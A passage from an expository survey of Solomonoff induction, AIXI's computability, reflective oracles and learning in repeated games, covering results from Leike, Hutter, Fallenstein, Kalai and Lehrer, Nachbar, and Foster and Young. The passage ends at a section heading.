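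Putnam's construction fails against M because it requires computing which value of the next bit is less likely, and only rising lower bounds on M(x0) and M(x1) are available. The bit that is behind now may overtake the other later, so the construction can never safely choose one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the construction to prove that M isn't computable. If M were computable, the construction would produce a computable sequence. Dominance would then require M to give the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at least some positive constant that doesn't depend on t. But by construction M gives them at most 2 to the power −t.

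M learns quickly, at least by the standard of total error. On a computable sequence, its total log loss is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. If that program has 100 bits, then the bit that M makes more likely is wrong at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs. For data from a computable measure μ, Solomonoff proved a similar bound:

Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant.

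E stands for the average over sequences drawn from μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If K(μ) is 100 bits and we ignore the constant, the right-hand side is about 34.7. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so on average there are fewer than 3,500 such forecasts over an infinite sequence. We can't tell from the bound when they occur. The constant depends on the universal machine, and a bad choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large.

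### Hutter's classification

Levin's class has a universal member, by the standard of dominance, and the computable measures don't. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, examined how unusual this is. There are seven classes to consider: the semimeasures at each of the four levels, and the measures at three of them, since lower semicomputable measures are the same as estimable ones. For each of the 49 ordered pairs, Hutter asked whether some member of the first class dominates every member of the second. The answer is yes for 15 pairs, and all 49 answers follow from four results:

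- Some lower semicomputable semimeasure dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures (Levin's result).
- Some limit-computable measure also dominates them all (due to Solomonoff).
- No estimable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.
- No limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

| Class | Does a member dominate the whole class? | Does some limit-computable measure dominate it? |
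|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | Yes |
| Estimable measures | No | Yes |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | Yes |
| Limit-computable measures | No | No |

Semimeasures at the computable, estimable and limit-computable levels have the same answers as the measures.

The third result uses Putnam's argument with a margin of error. An estimable predictor may assign the two possible next bits such similar probabilities that no algorithm can tell which is smaller. But an algorithm can estimate both probabilities within a small margin and write the bit with the lower estimate. With a suitable margin, the predictor assigns that bit a probability of at most 0.6, so it assigns the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

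*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that the fourth result follows from the third, because a function is limit-computable exactly when a machine with a halting oracle can estimate it. Suppose an algorithm's guesses converge to some value. The oracle can determine whether any later guess will differ from the current one by more than a given margin, because a program that searches for such a guess halts only if there is one. A machine with the oracle can therefore wait until the guesses have settled to within that margin, and then stop. Conversely, an algorithm without the oracle can guess the oracle's answers by assuming that each machine runs forever until it sees that machine halt. The proof of the third result still works when every machine in it has the oracle, and it then proves the fourth.

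Levin's class thus lies between two levels at which the diagonal argument succeeds. Hutter mentions a larger class, discovered by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that also contains its own mixture. He points out that there is no largest class that a limit-computable semimeasure dominates.

### Where the diagonal argument returns

M gives probabilities to whole sequences, but a predictor has to give a probability to the next symbol. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). An algorithm can approximate M(x1) and M(x) only from below, so its estimate of the ratio rises when its lower bound on M(x1) rises and falls when its lower bound on M(x) rises. The forecasts are therefore limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that they are not lower semicomputable.

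Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose an algorithm could produce rising guesses that approach M's probability of a 1. We could then build a sequence that starts with ones. M learns this pattern, so after enough ones its probability for another 1 exceeds one half, and eventually the guesses do too. At that point we write a 0 and start a new run of ones. M would also learn a sequence that continued with ones, so the same thing happens again. Repeating this gives a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, and just before each 0, M assigns a 1 a probability above one half. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence, so no such algorithm exists.

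The forecasts for 0 and 1 also add up to less than 1, because M is a semimeasure. Dividing each by their sum corrects this and gives a true measure. This measure still dominates everything that M does, since the correction never lowers the probability of a sequence, but it is only limit-computable. By Hutter's fourth result, no limit-computable measure dominates all the others. In particular, there is a limit-computable sequence for which the corrected predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

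For this reason Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right. M does nearly as well as any member of its class, so it could be called the best possible learner if that class contained every possible method of prediction. But a method of prediction is a rule for forecasting the next symbol, and if we allow rules that are only as computable as M's own forecasts, we must allow all the limit-computable ones. Neither that class nor any higher class in the arithmetical hierarchy has a best member.

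This is a strong argument against calling M the best of all methods, but it doesn't affect the convergence theorem. Defenders can settle for the claim that M learns every computable measure. Sterkenburg replies that if computability no longer matters, the plain mixture of all computable measures is just as reliable, and it is a true measure from the start. Defenders can fairly answer that some incomputable predictors are harder to approximate than others. Hutter describes the plain mixture as completely incomputable, whereas an ordinary algorithm can approximate M's forecasts and improve them for as long as it runs.

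A predictor that approximates M has to stop at some point and make its forecast. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the predictor is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no computable rule does, no algorithm can produce the forecasts. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that anyone who relies on approximation also loses a common defense of M. M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Its defenders usually reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because all versions of M converge to the same forecasts, but computable approximations to two versions need not converge.

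*Embedded Agency* offers a more modest interpretation of M that doesn't assume the world is computable. On every sequence, M's total loss still exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. This seems the most defensible claim for M. It compares M only with weaker predictors, which is a drawback only when the world contains something stronger than them, such as other learners like M.

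### AIXI and the environments it considers

*AIXI* is Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. At each step the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment takes the agent's actions so far and assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. AIXI's class contains every environment whose probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. As before, the mixture of the whole class is also a member. AIXI uses this mixture to choose the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the mixture as AIXI's world model.

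The world model belongs to the class, but AIXI, the agent that uses it, does not. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an environment to defeat AIXI and so prove that it isn't computable. If AIXI were computable, there would also be a computable environment that runs a copy of AIXI, compares the agent's actions with the copy's, and gives a reward of 0 as long as they agree. It would give a reward of 1 at every step after the first difference.

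This environment has some positive weight in the mixture, say 1/1000. AIXI always agrees with its copy, so it receives only zeros and learns to expect zeros if it carries on. Eventually the average reward it expects from carrying on falls below 1/1000. But the environment has predicted every reward correctly and with certainty, so its weight is still at least 1/1000, and any other action in this environment leads to an average reward of 1. Another action is therefore worth at least 1/1000, which is more than the action AIXI takes. This contradicts the assumption that AIXI chooses the best action.

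AIXI isn't even limit-computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and increasingly accurate estimates will eventually show a difference if there is one but can never confirm a tie. Second, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Under that definition, AIXI chooses an action that gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever over one that gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops responding. Leike and Hutter change the definition so that all rewards count, and accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. This agent is limit-computable. For some universal machines, however, it still isn't computable, because its choices could be used to determine whether any given program halts.

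Suppose the environment contains a second AIXI whose moves the first agent observes. The second AIXI always makes a move, so the environment loses no probability and is a measure. If it were lower semicomputable, it would also be estimable, and an algorithm could then compute the second AIXI's moves, which the proof above rules out. The environment is therefore not in the first agent's class. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, theorems that assume the true environment is in that class then don't apply.

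AIXI wouldn't necessarily do badly against its twin. Its total loss in predicting the twin's moves would still exceed that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. But its forecasts aren't guaranteed to converge to what the twin will do. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a more basic problem than the fact that nobody can run AIXI. The theory explains rational action only for an agent much larger than the world it acts in, and two agents of equal size can't each be much larger than a world that contains the other.

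## Reflective oracles: answering questions about machines that ask the same oracle

AIXI's class doesn't include a second AIXI, and giving the machines in the class an ordinary oracle, such as a halting oracle, doesn't change that. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that whichever ordinary oracle the machines have, the best predictor for the corresponding version of Levin's class makes forecasts that only a stronger oracle can compute.

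A *reflective oracle*, defined by Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, closes this gap. It is a randomising device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can query the same device. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, traces the idea to Fallenstein's earlier work on agents that use logic to predict one another, and to Christiano's suggestion to adapt that work to Turing machines.

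### The definition and the liar machine

A query consists of a probabilistic Turing machine M and a fraction p from 0 to 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. For now, suppose that M always halts and outputs 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if its answers follow three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is no.
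- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

M can query the oracle too, even about itself, and each query gets a fresh random answer. The rules therefore require the probabilities of the oracle's answers to be consistent with the output probabilities of the machines that use those answers, but they don't provide a way to find the answers.

The *liar machine* asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, and the liar would never output 1. If 1 − a were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no with certainty, and the liar would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − a must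 be one half. As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query yes or no with equal probability.

Other queries require a biased coin. Suppose M asks the same question about itself, then outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is no and 0.2 if it is yes. Overall, M outputs 1 with probability

0.9(1 − a) + 0.2a = 0.9 − 0.7a.

If a were 0, M would output 1 with probability 0.9, and the oracle should have answered yes. If a were 1, the probability would be 0.2, and the oracle should have answered no. So 0.9 − 0.7a must equal 0.5, which gives a = 4/7. The oracle answers yes about 57 per cent of the time, and M outputs 1 exactly half the time. If M asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, a would be 6/7 and M would output 1 with probability 0.3. With a threshold of 0.95, the oracle doesn't need to randomize, because M's probability of outputting 1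 is below 0.95 whatever the oracle answers.

The table shows which answers are consistent for each of several machines when the question is whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above one half.

| What the machine does | Possible values of a | Probability that it outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 after no, 0 after yes (the liar) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outputs 1 with probability 0.9 after no, 0.2 after yes | 4/7 | 1/2 |
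| Outputs 1 after yes, 0 after no | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Ignores the oracle and flips a fair coin | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

Asking several times doesn't help a machine contradict the oracle. Suppose a liar asks three times and does the opposite of the majority answer. If each answer is yes with probability a, the majority is yes with probability 3a² − 2a³. This is one half when a is one half, so the oracle can still answer consistently by flipping a fair coin.

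In matching pennies, each program can query the oracle about whether the other plays heads with probability above one half, then play the winning reply. Neither program runs the other's code, so there is no infinite regress. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both programs play heads with probability exactly one half.

### Why a consistent set of answers exists

For a single machine that queries only about itself, a graph nearly proves that a consistent value of a exists. As a rises from 0 to 1, the machine's probability of outputting 1 changes continuously. The rules for the oracle, drawn on the same axes, form a step with a vertical edge at the threshold, where every value of a is allowed. A continuous curve from one side of the square to the other must cross this step, and a is consistent where they cross. But machines can also ask about other machines, which ask about still others,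 so a general proof has to show that all the answers can be consistent at once.

Fallenstein and colleagues start from an arbitrary guess at two infinite tables. One table lists the probability of a yes for every query. The other lists, for every machine at every possible stage of its computation, the probability that it will go on to output 1. The proof corrects the second table by looking one step ahead:

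| The machine's next step | Its corrected probability of outputting 1 |
|---|---|
| Halt with output 1 | 1 |
| Halt with output 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary step | The old entry for the stage it reaches |
| A coin flip | The average of the old entries for the two stages it may reach |
| A query to the oracle | The same average, weighted by the old probability of a yes |

The correction applies the three rules for reflective oracles to the first table. The corrected probability of a yes is 1 if the machine's old entry is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is a permitted correction of itself.

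The correction is a *set-valued map*, because it may permit many pairs of tables, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions. It guarantees a fixed point, here a point that belongs to its own set, if three conditions hold. First, the space must be compact and convex, as a space of tables of numbers from 0 to 1 is. Second, each point's set must be non-empty and convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Third, if a sequence of guesses converges, and a sequence of permitted corrections to them converges too, the limit of the corrections must be a permitted correction of the limit of the guesses.

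The oracle needs randomness to meet the second condition. If it could answer only "certainly yes" or "certainly no" at the threshold, the permitted values would be 0 and 1, with a gap between them. The theorem would then not apply, and the liar machine shows that its conclusion would be false.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for a finite set of queries that refer only to one another. The proof turns the queries into a game whose Nash equilibria determine the answers.

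### Machines that may never halt

The second table has an entry q for each machine, even one that may run forever. Looking ahead one step at a time shows that q is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle answers as if the machine always halted and output 1 with probability q.

If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2, its q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. This step, called *completion*, turns the machine's semimeasure, whose output probabilities can sum to less than 1, into a measure, whose output probabilities sum to 1. According to jessicata, an earlier definition required the oracle to answer no for any machine that wouldn't halt with every possible oracle. Changing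 this made it much simpler to build a version of Solomonoff's predictor.

A machine can find any other machine's q by *binary search*, which halves the range of possible values with each query. If q is 0.6, the search begins like this:

| Threshold | Answer | q lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | No | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | Yes | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
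| 0.59375 | Yes | 0.59375 and 0.625 |

Twenty queries determine q to within a millionth. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but q is still at one end of the remaining range after either answer. The search uses only the machine's description and never runs the machine, so it works even on machines that don't halt.

Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, which lets the oracle randomise at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example above. Two searches may therefore end at different values, and the completed probability is their average. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single q because it extends more easily to machines with more than two possible outputs. Each output then has its own q, and these values add up to 1.

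A machine can also output 1 with probability exactly q. It flips a fair coin until it gets heads. If that takes k flips, it finds the kth binary digit of q by binary search and outputs that digit. The chance of needing k flips is 2^(−k), so the probability of outputting 1 is the sum of 2^(−k) over every k for which the kth digit is 1, which equals q. If q has two binary expansions, both give the same sum.

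One machine can do this for every machine i and every input x, so the completed machines have a universal member by the standard of exact simulation. Unlike Turing's universal machine, it halts with probability 1. The machine in the diagonal argument outputs the opposite of its own simulated output, so q must equal 1 − q, and the machine outputs each digit with probability 1/2.

### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

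Kakutani's theorem implies that a reflective oracle exists but provides no way to find one. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates one in the limit. The algorithm lists all queries and builds *partial oracles*. A partial oracle of level k gives the probability of a "yes" answer to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).

To test a partial oracle, the algorithm runs the machines in those k queries for k steps each and adds up the probabilities of the outputs they have produced so far. It abandons any run that makes a query beyond the first k and allows for rounding errors in the answers, so the totals never exceed the true probabilities under any full oracle that rounds to this partial one. To pass, the partial oracle must answer yes to a query about p if the machine's total for output 1 is above p, and no if its total for output 0 is above 1 − p.

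When a partial oracle passes, the algorithm extends it by adding an answer to the next query and adjusting the earlier answers. The step from level k to level k + 1 can change each earlier probability by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, the algorithm backtracks and tries another partial oracle at a lower level.

Suppose the liar's query is first on the list, and the algorithm starts by assigning probability 0 to yes. This answer passes until the algorithm reaches a level at which it runs the liar long enough to see its output. From then on, only the answer 1/2 passes. But an answer that starts at 0 can rise by at most 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, so it never reaches 1/2. The algorithm eventually runs out of extensions, returns to the first level and tries another answer.

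The search can't fail, because a reflective oracle exists and its answers, rounded to the right precision, pass the test at every level. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the algorithm revises each level only finitely often, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable. However, the algorithm can't determine at any stage whether it will have to backtrack again.

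This result is about computability and is not a practical method, since level 10 alone has more than 10³⁰ partial oracles. The post *resource limited reflective oracles* describes a variant that answers questions only about machines that finish quickly. An ordinary algorithm can compute this variant.

### Uncomputable, but not a halting oracle

No reflective oracle is computable. If an algorithm could estimate the probability of every answer to within 1/3, some machine could use it to estimate the oracle's answer to the liar's question about that machine, then do the opposite of what the likelier answer indicates. This machine uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 either always or never, and the oracle's answer must be certain. An estimate within 1/3 distinguishes a certain yes from a certain no, so the machine would do the opposite of a correct answer, which is impossible. The liar machine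 avoids this contradiction because it receives only a random answer, not its probability.

A reflective oracle answers questions about every machine, but the obvious way to solve the halting problem with it fails. The method is to ask about a machine that runs a given program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program halts, q is 1. If it doesn't, the machine never outputs anything, and q can be any number from 0 to 1. At a threshold of one half, a no proves that the program runs forever, but the oracle can answer yes whether or not the program halts.

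Leike and colleagues show that no other method works with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with the limit-computable oracle that their search produces, so machines with that oracle could solve the halting problem. They could therefore estimate any limit-computable number to any given precision, including the probabilities of the oracle's answers, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

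The result doesn't cover every reflective oracle. Take a machine that never outputs anything. Its q for each input is unconstrained, so we can choose these values freely, and the existence proof still supplies consistent answers to all other queries. We could set q to 1 for input i if program i halts and to 0 if it doesn't. Machines with the resulting oracle could solve the halting problem by looking up these values. Wyeth and colleagues use the same construction to show that every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so not all reflective oracles are limit-computable.

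A reflective oracle solves the *consistent guessing problem*, which is easier than the halting problem. The task is to guess a program's output, and the guess must be right whenever the program outputs 0 or 1. If the program never halts, any guess will do. No algorithm can solve this problem either, but a solution can be much weaker than a halting oracle. A comment on the post *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* derives this from the classical low basis theorem. The theorem provides solutions that are "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines that use such a solution is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

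### A class that contains its own best predictor

All completed machines that use the same fixed reflective oracle form a class. Each machine now takes the symbols seen so far as input and outputs a prediction of the next symbol. An algorithm can list this class, unlike the class of computable measures, because it only has to list the machines. The oracle completes those that don't always halt, so every machine on the list defines a measure.

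With simple weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the Bayesian mixture of this class is a member of it, because each forecast is a ratio of two quantities that a machine with the oracle can estimate by binary search. Like any Bayesian mixture, it dominates every member of its class, including itself.

Solomonoff's theory uses weights that favour machines with short descriptions, and these cause more trouble. They are only lower semicomputable, and they may add up to less than 1. The mixture's forecasts are then ratios of two rising approximations, as M's were. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this obstacle with a machine Q that uses its own source code. After the history x, Q outputs the symbol b with probability

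(w(1)·ν₁(xb) + w(2)·ν₂(xb) + …) / ζ(x),

where ζ is the completion of Q itself. Q finds ζ(x) by asking the oracle what Q would have predicted after each shorter history. It can estimate this denominator to any precision, so only the numerator is still rising, and the whole fraction has a rising approximation. That is enough for a machine to output b with the required probability. Q sometimes runs forever, and the oracle completes it. Completion never lowers a probability, so

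ζ(xb) = ζ(x)·ζ(b | x) ≥ w(1)·ν₁(xb) + w(2)·ν₂(xb) + … ≥ w(i)·νᵢ(xb).

ζ therefore belongs to the class and dominates every member.

This class contains a counterpart of the contrarian that rules out a universal member among the computable predictors, but here the contrarian does not rule one out. It queries the oracle on whether the mixture's forecast for a 1 is above one half, and outputs 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. Suppose the mixture's weights add up to 1, the contrarian's current weight is 0.2, and the other members' average forecast is 0.6. If the contrarian outputs 1 with probability 0.1, the mixture's forecast is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is exactly 0.5. At that value the oracle can randomise, and it must answer yes 90 per cent of the time to give the contrarian that probability.

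If the contrarian's weight is only 0.01, the mixture's forecast lies between 0.594 and 0.604 whatever the contrarian does. The oracle therefore answers yes with certainty, and the contrarian outputs 0. The contrarian predicted this 0 with certainty, while the mixture gave 0 a probability below one half, so the contrarian's weight more than doubles. If the contrarian produces the data and has a prior weight of 1/1000, dominance implies that fewer than ten such steps occur on average. At all other steps, the mixture's forecast is exactly one half.

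Wyeth and colleagues show that the class contains every estimable measure, whichever reflective oracle we fix. It is strictly larger than the class of estimable measures, because it also contains ζ, which dominates every estimable measure, and no estimable predictor does that. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are all the forecasts in the class. But the class can't contain every limit-computable measure, because ζ would then be a limit-computable measure that dominates every limit-computable measure, and Hutter proved that no such measure exists.

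| Class | Does a member dominate the class? | Can the class's own machines compute that member's forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | There is no such member |
| Levin's semimeasures | Yes | No |
| Completed machines with one reflective oracle | Yes | Yes |

The last column is relevant to Sterkenburg's objection to M, which is that no prediction method is the best among those as computable as M's forecasts. The objection doesn't apply to ζ, because ζ's forecasts are no harder to compute than those of the predictors it dominates.

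Kusum shows that this closure also has practical consequences for learning. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that M can fail to learn this pattern if the odd bits depend on M's own forecasts, although a normalised version of M succeeds. Kusum compares ζ with a predictor that follows the rule on even bits and copies ζ's forecasts on odd bits. This predictor is in the class because machines in the class can use ζ's forecasts. It has the same loss as ζ on odd bits and no loss on even bits. So if its prior weight is 1/1000, ζ's total loss on all the even bits is at most 9.97 bits, even if an adversary who sees ζ's forecasts chooses the odd bits.

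Kusum also constructs a dominant member whose forecasts can be used to reconstruct every member of the class. The construction puts the forecasts of all members, after all histories, in one numbered list. It then changes the dominant predictor's forecast after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After the nth of these, the new probability of a 1 is 1/3 + p/3, where p is the nth number on the list. Anyone who can ask for this forecast can recover p by multiplying it by 3 and subtracting 1. Since a sequence can begin with at most one of these histories, the change lowers the probability of any sequence by at most a factor of 3, which adds at most about 1.6 bits of log loss. Whether the original dominant predictor already has this property is an open question.

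### What the construction costs

There is more than one reflective oracle, and the differences between them affect more than machines that run forever. The third machine in the first table outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. One reflective oracle always answers yes, so the machine always outputs 1. Another always answers no, so the machine always outputs 0. A third answers at random, and the machine outputs 1 half the time. All three oracles are perfectly accurate, but the machine's behaviour depends on the answer in each case, so the oracle helps determine the fact it reports. A halting oracle reports a fact that doesn't depend on its answer.

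The same happens when two machines ask about each other. Suppose each outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers that the other is more likely than not to output 1. Then both may always output 1, both may never do so, or each may do so half the time, and you can't tell which from their source code. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the choice of oracle can also determine which Nash equilibrium the players of a game reach. It is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle.

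The class also depends on the oracle. Every measure belongs to the class of some reflective oracle, but each class is countable, so no single class contains them all. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any measures besides the estimable ones belong to the class of every reflective oracle.

Finally, the class is closed only for machines that receive the oracle's random answers. A machine with a list of the answers' probabilities could look up the liar's question about itself, output 0 if a yes is at least as likely as a no, and 1 otherwise. No reflective oracle could answer that question correctly. If the oracle is limit-computable, this machine's output is too, even though the machine lies outside the class that the oracle describes.

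## Players who learn to predict each other: the grain of truth problem

The machines that share a reflective oracle include one that learns to predict all of them. If the machines are players in a game, the class must also contain best responses to what they predict. Game theorists have looked for such a class since 1993 for *repeated games*, in which the same people play the same game, such as matching pennies, round after round forever. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next move after every possible history. Players care about their payoffs in all rounds, but later rounds count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before.

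### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Classical game theory expects players to reach a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't obvious why they would. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option with equal probability. Yet, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, someone who has seen an opponent usually choose rock would naturally choose paper. Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players who respond to each other's past choices like this can still end up close to equilibrium.

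Their players know their own payoffs and see every move. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs. Players don't have to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Suppose every player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. Then for every ε above 0, with probability 1, play eventually becomes and stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. "Close" means that, with high probability, future moves have nearly the same probabilities as in such an equilibrium.

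The grain of truth makes each player's forecasts converge to the truth, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, and a best response to nearly correct forecasts is nearly a best response to the truth. But the forecasts become accurate only for what actually happens, so a player may go on believing, wrongly, that an opponent would react badly to a move the player never makes. Play can still approach that of a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict how players would react to moves that nobody makes. The same play would occur in an equilibrium where the opponent really would react that way.

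### A small class that works until tit-for-tat joins it

The theorem is useful only if the players' priors can have a grain of truth. With a class of just one Nash equilibrium, the priors trivially do, but the players have nothing to learn. Kalai and Lehrer's example is a class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs might be as follows.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
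|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

For each round t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that never defects first.

Whatever prior a player has over this class, the class contains a best response. Once anyone has defected, every member defects forever, and the best response is to do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first, and the class contains a strategy for each possible decision.

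Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a player believes that the opponent will either defect from round 10 on or never defect first. If the player defects from round 9 on, they get 4 and then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 13 at round 9. If the player cooperates for as long as the opponent does, the total is 30 against an opponent who never defects first and 11.1 against one who defects from round 10 on. Cooperating is therefore better if the probability that the opponent never defects first is above about 10 per cent. Leike and colleagues note that if both players have priors that cover the whole class, they either cooperate forever or at some point both start to defect forever.

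Adding one more strategy, *tit-for-tat*, can mean that the class no longer contains a player's best strategy. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. MIRI describes a player who thinks the opponent very probably always defects but may be playing tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, this player should defect in the first round if the chance of tit-for-tat is below 37 per cent. If the opponent cooperates in that round, the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and the player should cooperate from then on. The opponent will defect once in return, so the player gets 0 in the next round and 3 in every round after that. This is worth 27, compared with 10 for continued defection.

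No strategy in the enlarged class behaves like this, because the original members never cooperate after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first. Adding the missing strategy may not help, because the best responses may then change again.

Larger classes can fail too. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider short-sighted players of a game like matching pennies. Each believes that the other flips a coin with some unknown bias, and the prior covers every bias from 0 to 1. Almost any estimate of the bias makes one move strictly better, so each player always makes a definite move. The better move changes as the estimates change, so neither player behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, and neither prior covers the opponent's actual behavior.

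### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended a theorem from 1997 that makes this difficulty general. It applies to repeated games in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does better by seeing the opponent's move first than by revealing a definite move first. Matching pennies is such a game. In the form that Wyeth and colleagues give, the theorem rules out any class of strategies that meets all of these conditions:

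- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- *Purity*: for some ε above 0, every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which makes only moves that the randomised strategy makes with probability above ε.
- *Consistency*: each player has a strategy in the class that is a best response to that player's beliefs, or within ε of one.

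Matching pennies shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose a class meets them all. By consistency, the player who wins when the coins match has a best response in the class. By purity, this strategy has a deterministic counterpart, D, which makes only moves that the original might make. Those moves are all optimal, so D is also a best response. By caution and symmetry, the opponent's class contains a strategy that works out D's move in every round and plays the other side, so D always loses to it. By learnability, the player who uses D comes to expect this and would do better by flipping a coin, which wins half the time, so D is not a best response, which is a contradiction.

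This is a diagonal argument that relies on pure strategies because they prescribe definite moves, which another strategy can contradict. Nachbar concludes that richer beliefs don't help. If players can learn to predict every strategy they anticipate, and they anticipate a rich enough set, then neither anticipates any of the other's best responses.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young's result covers players who learn from observed moves in any way, Bayesian or not, with any class of models and any prior. They start from a game such as matching pennies and change each payoff by a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. Each player knows only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and may be patient or short-sighted. Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability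 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium. A player counts as having learned if the average squared error of the forecast probabilities goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

If two short-sighted players of matching pennies both predict each other well, at least one of them must randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose the second player wins an amount a by playing heads against tails, b by playing tails against heads, and nothing otherwise. If this player forecasts heads from the first player with probability 0.45, the two moves tie only if 0.55a = 0.45b, which means that a/b is exactly 9/11.

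The forecast can depend only on the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so at most about a million values of a/b allow a tie in the next round. Over all rounds, only countably many values allow a tie, so the probability that randomly drawn payoffs have one of these ratios is zero.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might respond to each other predictably, without randomising. Foster and Young use the fact that one player's gains are nearly the other's losses. Each player can nearly break even by flipping a coin, so neither expects to do much worse than that. If both predict well, their expected gains nearly cancel, so neither expects to do much better. But a player who foresaw a definite move would expect a sure win. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties.

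In *fictitious play*, each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past moves to forecast the next one, and makes the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, as in the equilibrium, so an outside observer might not notice that the players fail to predict each other. They keep making definite moves while their opponents forecast something close to a coin flip.

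The theorem depends on perfect rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players hold a hypothesis about the opponent, test it often against recent moves, and replace it when it fails. Their strategies are only within ε of the best reply to their beliefs, so they can randomise between actions even when the expected payoffs aren't exactly equal. Their play is near equilibrium most of the time. This relaxes the rationality requirement, whereas solving the grain of truth problem requires a class in which players can be fully rational.

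### One oracle call picks a best action

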